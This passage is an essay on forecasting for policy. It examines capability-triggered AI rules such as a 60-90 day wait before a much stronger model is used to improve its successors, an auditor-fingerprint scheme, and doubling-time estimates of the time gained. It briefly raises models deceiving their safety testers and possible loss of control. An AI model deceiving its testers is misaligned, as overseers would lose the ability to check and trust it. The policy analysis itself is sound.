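This agrees with the record of forecasts, in which prices with long histories were easier to predict than uses. Van Veen and Ortt consider scenarios applicable everywhere, but this is partly because scenarios are not presented as true, so no outcome can count against them. The comparison can help in choosing a method, but four case studies can't show that organisations using scenarios make better decisions.

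### Rules that wait for a measurement

A policy can also include instructions for changing it. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions falling but limits the cost. A government could, for instance, cap emissions and sell extra permits whenever their price rises above £100, without having to predict when or whether that would happen.

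Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a rule of this kind for AI. One of the five principles for legislation in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He suggests that a company that develops a model with "significantly greater capabilities" should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

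Amodei leaves open how to measure "significantly greater". A slightly earlier proposal by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, is more specific:

1. The developer regularly files a fingerprint of the model it is training with an auditor.
2. The rule covers the model if it is above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
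3. For a fixed number of days after filing, the developer may use that version only for safety testing.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early for a specific purpose.

The comparison in the second step prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by improving its models a little at a time. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some index, and each new model scores two points higher than the one before. The first two models don't have to wait, but the third does, because it is six points above the last model that waited.

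Neither proposal depends on a date. The wait begins when much stronger models arrive, whether that is in 2027 or 2040. A law with a schedule would have been less reliable. Inspections timed by the expert panel's spring 2026 forecast of time horizons would have begun about seven months late, because by May AI had nearly reached the time horizon forecast for the end of the year.

### The predictions such rules need

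A measurement can start a clock immediately, but it can't train an inspector. If a response takes L months to prepare and the measured ability doubles every T months, the ability will grow during the preparation by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A plan triggered by a level of AI capability instead of a date still requires a forecast of how fast capability will grow. Suppose a government wants specialist inspectors in place by the time AI systems can complete tasks that take people 1,000 hours, and training them takes 18 months. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, it will grow 32-fold during the training, so training has to start when the horizon reaches about 31 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow only about sixfold, and training can start at about 170 hours. The longest horizon in November was 27 hours, so the government should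 start within a month under the first assumption but could wait about a year and a half under the second.

The rule also assumes that the measured ability will continue to indicate danger. A model's time horizon on software tasks may be a poor guide to whether it can deceive its testers. Setting the wait at 60 days requires another prediction, about what testers can find in that time. Annawang expects the problems of more capable models to take longer to appear, for example when many copies work together or a model remembers earlier tasks, and suggests lengthening the wait over time.

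It is even harder to predict how much time the rule would gain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop altogether, assumes that six more generations of models would lead to a loss of control and that nothing useful happens during each wait. On those assumptions, waits of 14 days would gain 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months.

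However, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), companies would probably continue their research with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. Both papers' estimates also come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But if they are roughly correct, the proposed wait would gain much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

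A longer wait would gain more time, but its effect also depends on competitors. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A rule that delays them by five months would leave seven months of a twelve-month lead but only one month of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is longer than any such lead, so he favours an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland can both support a rule without predicting when dangerous AI will arrive, but to choose how many days the wait should last, they still have to predict how quickly other countries would catch up.
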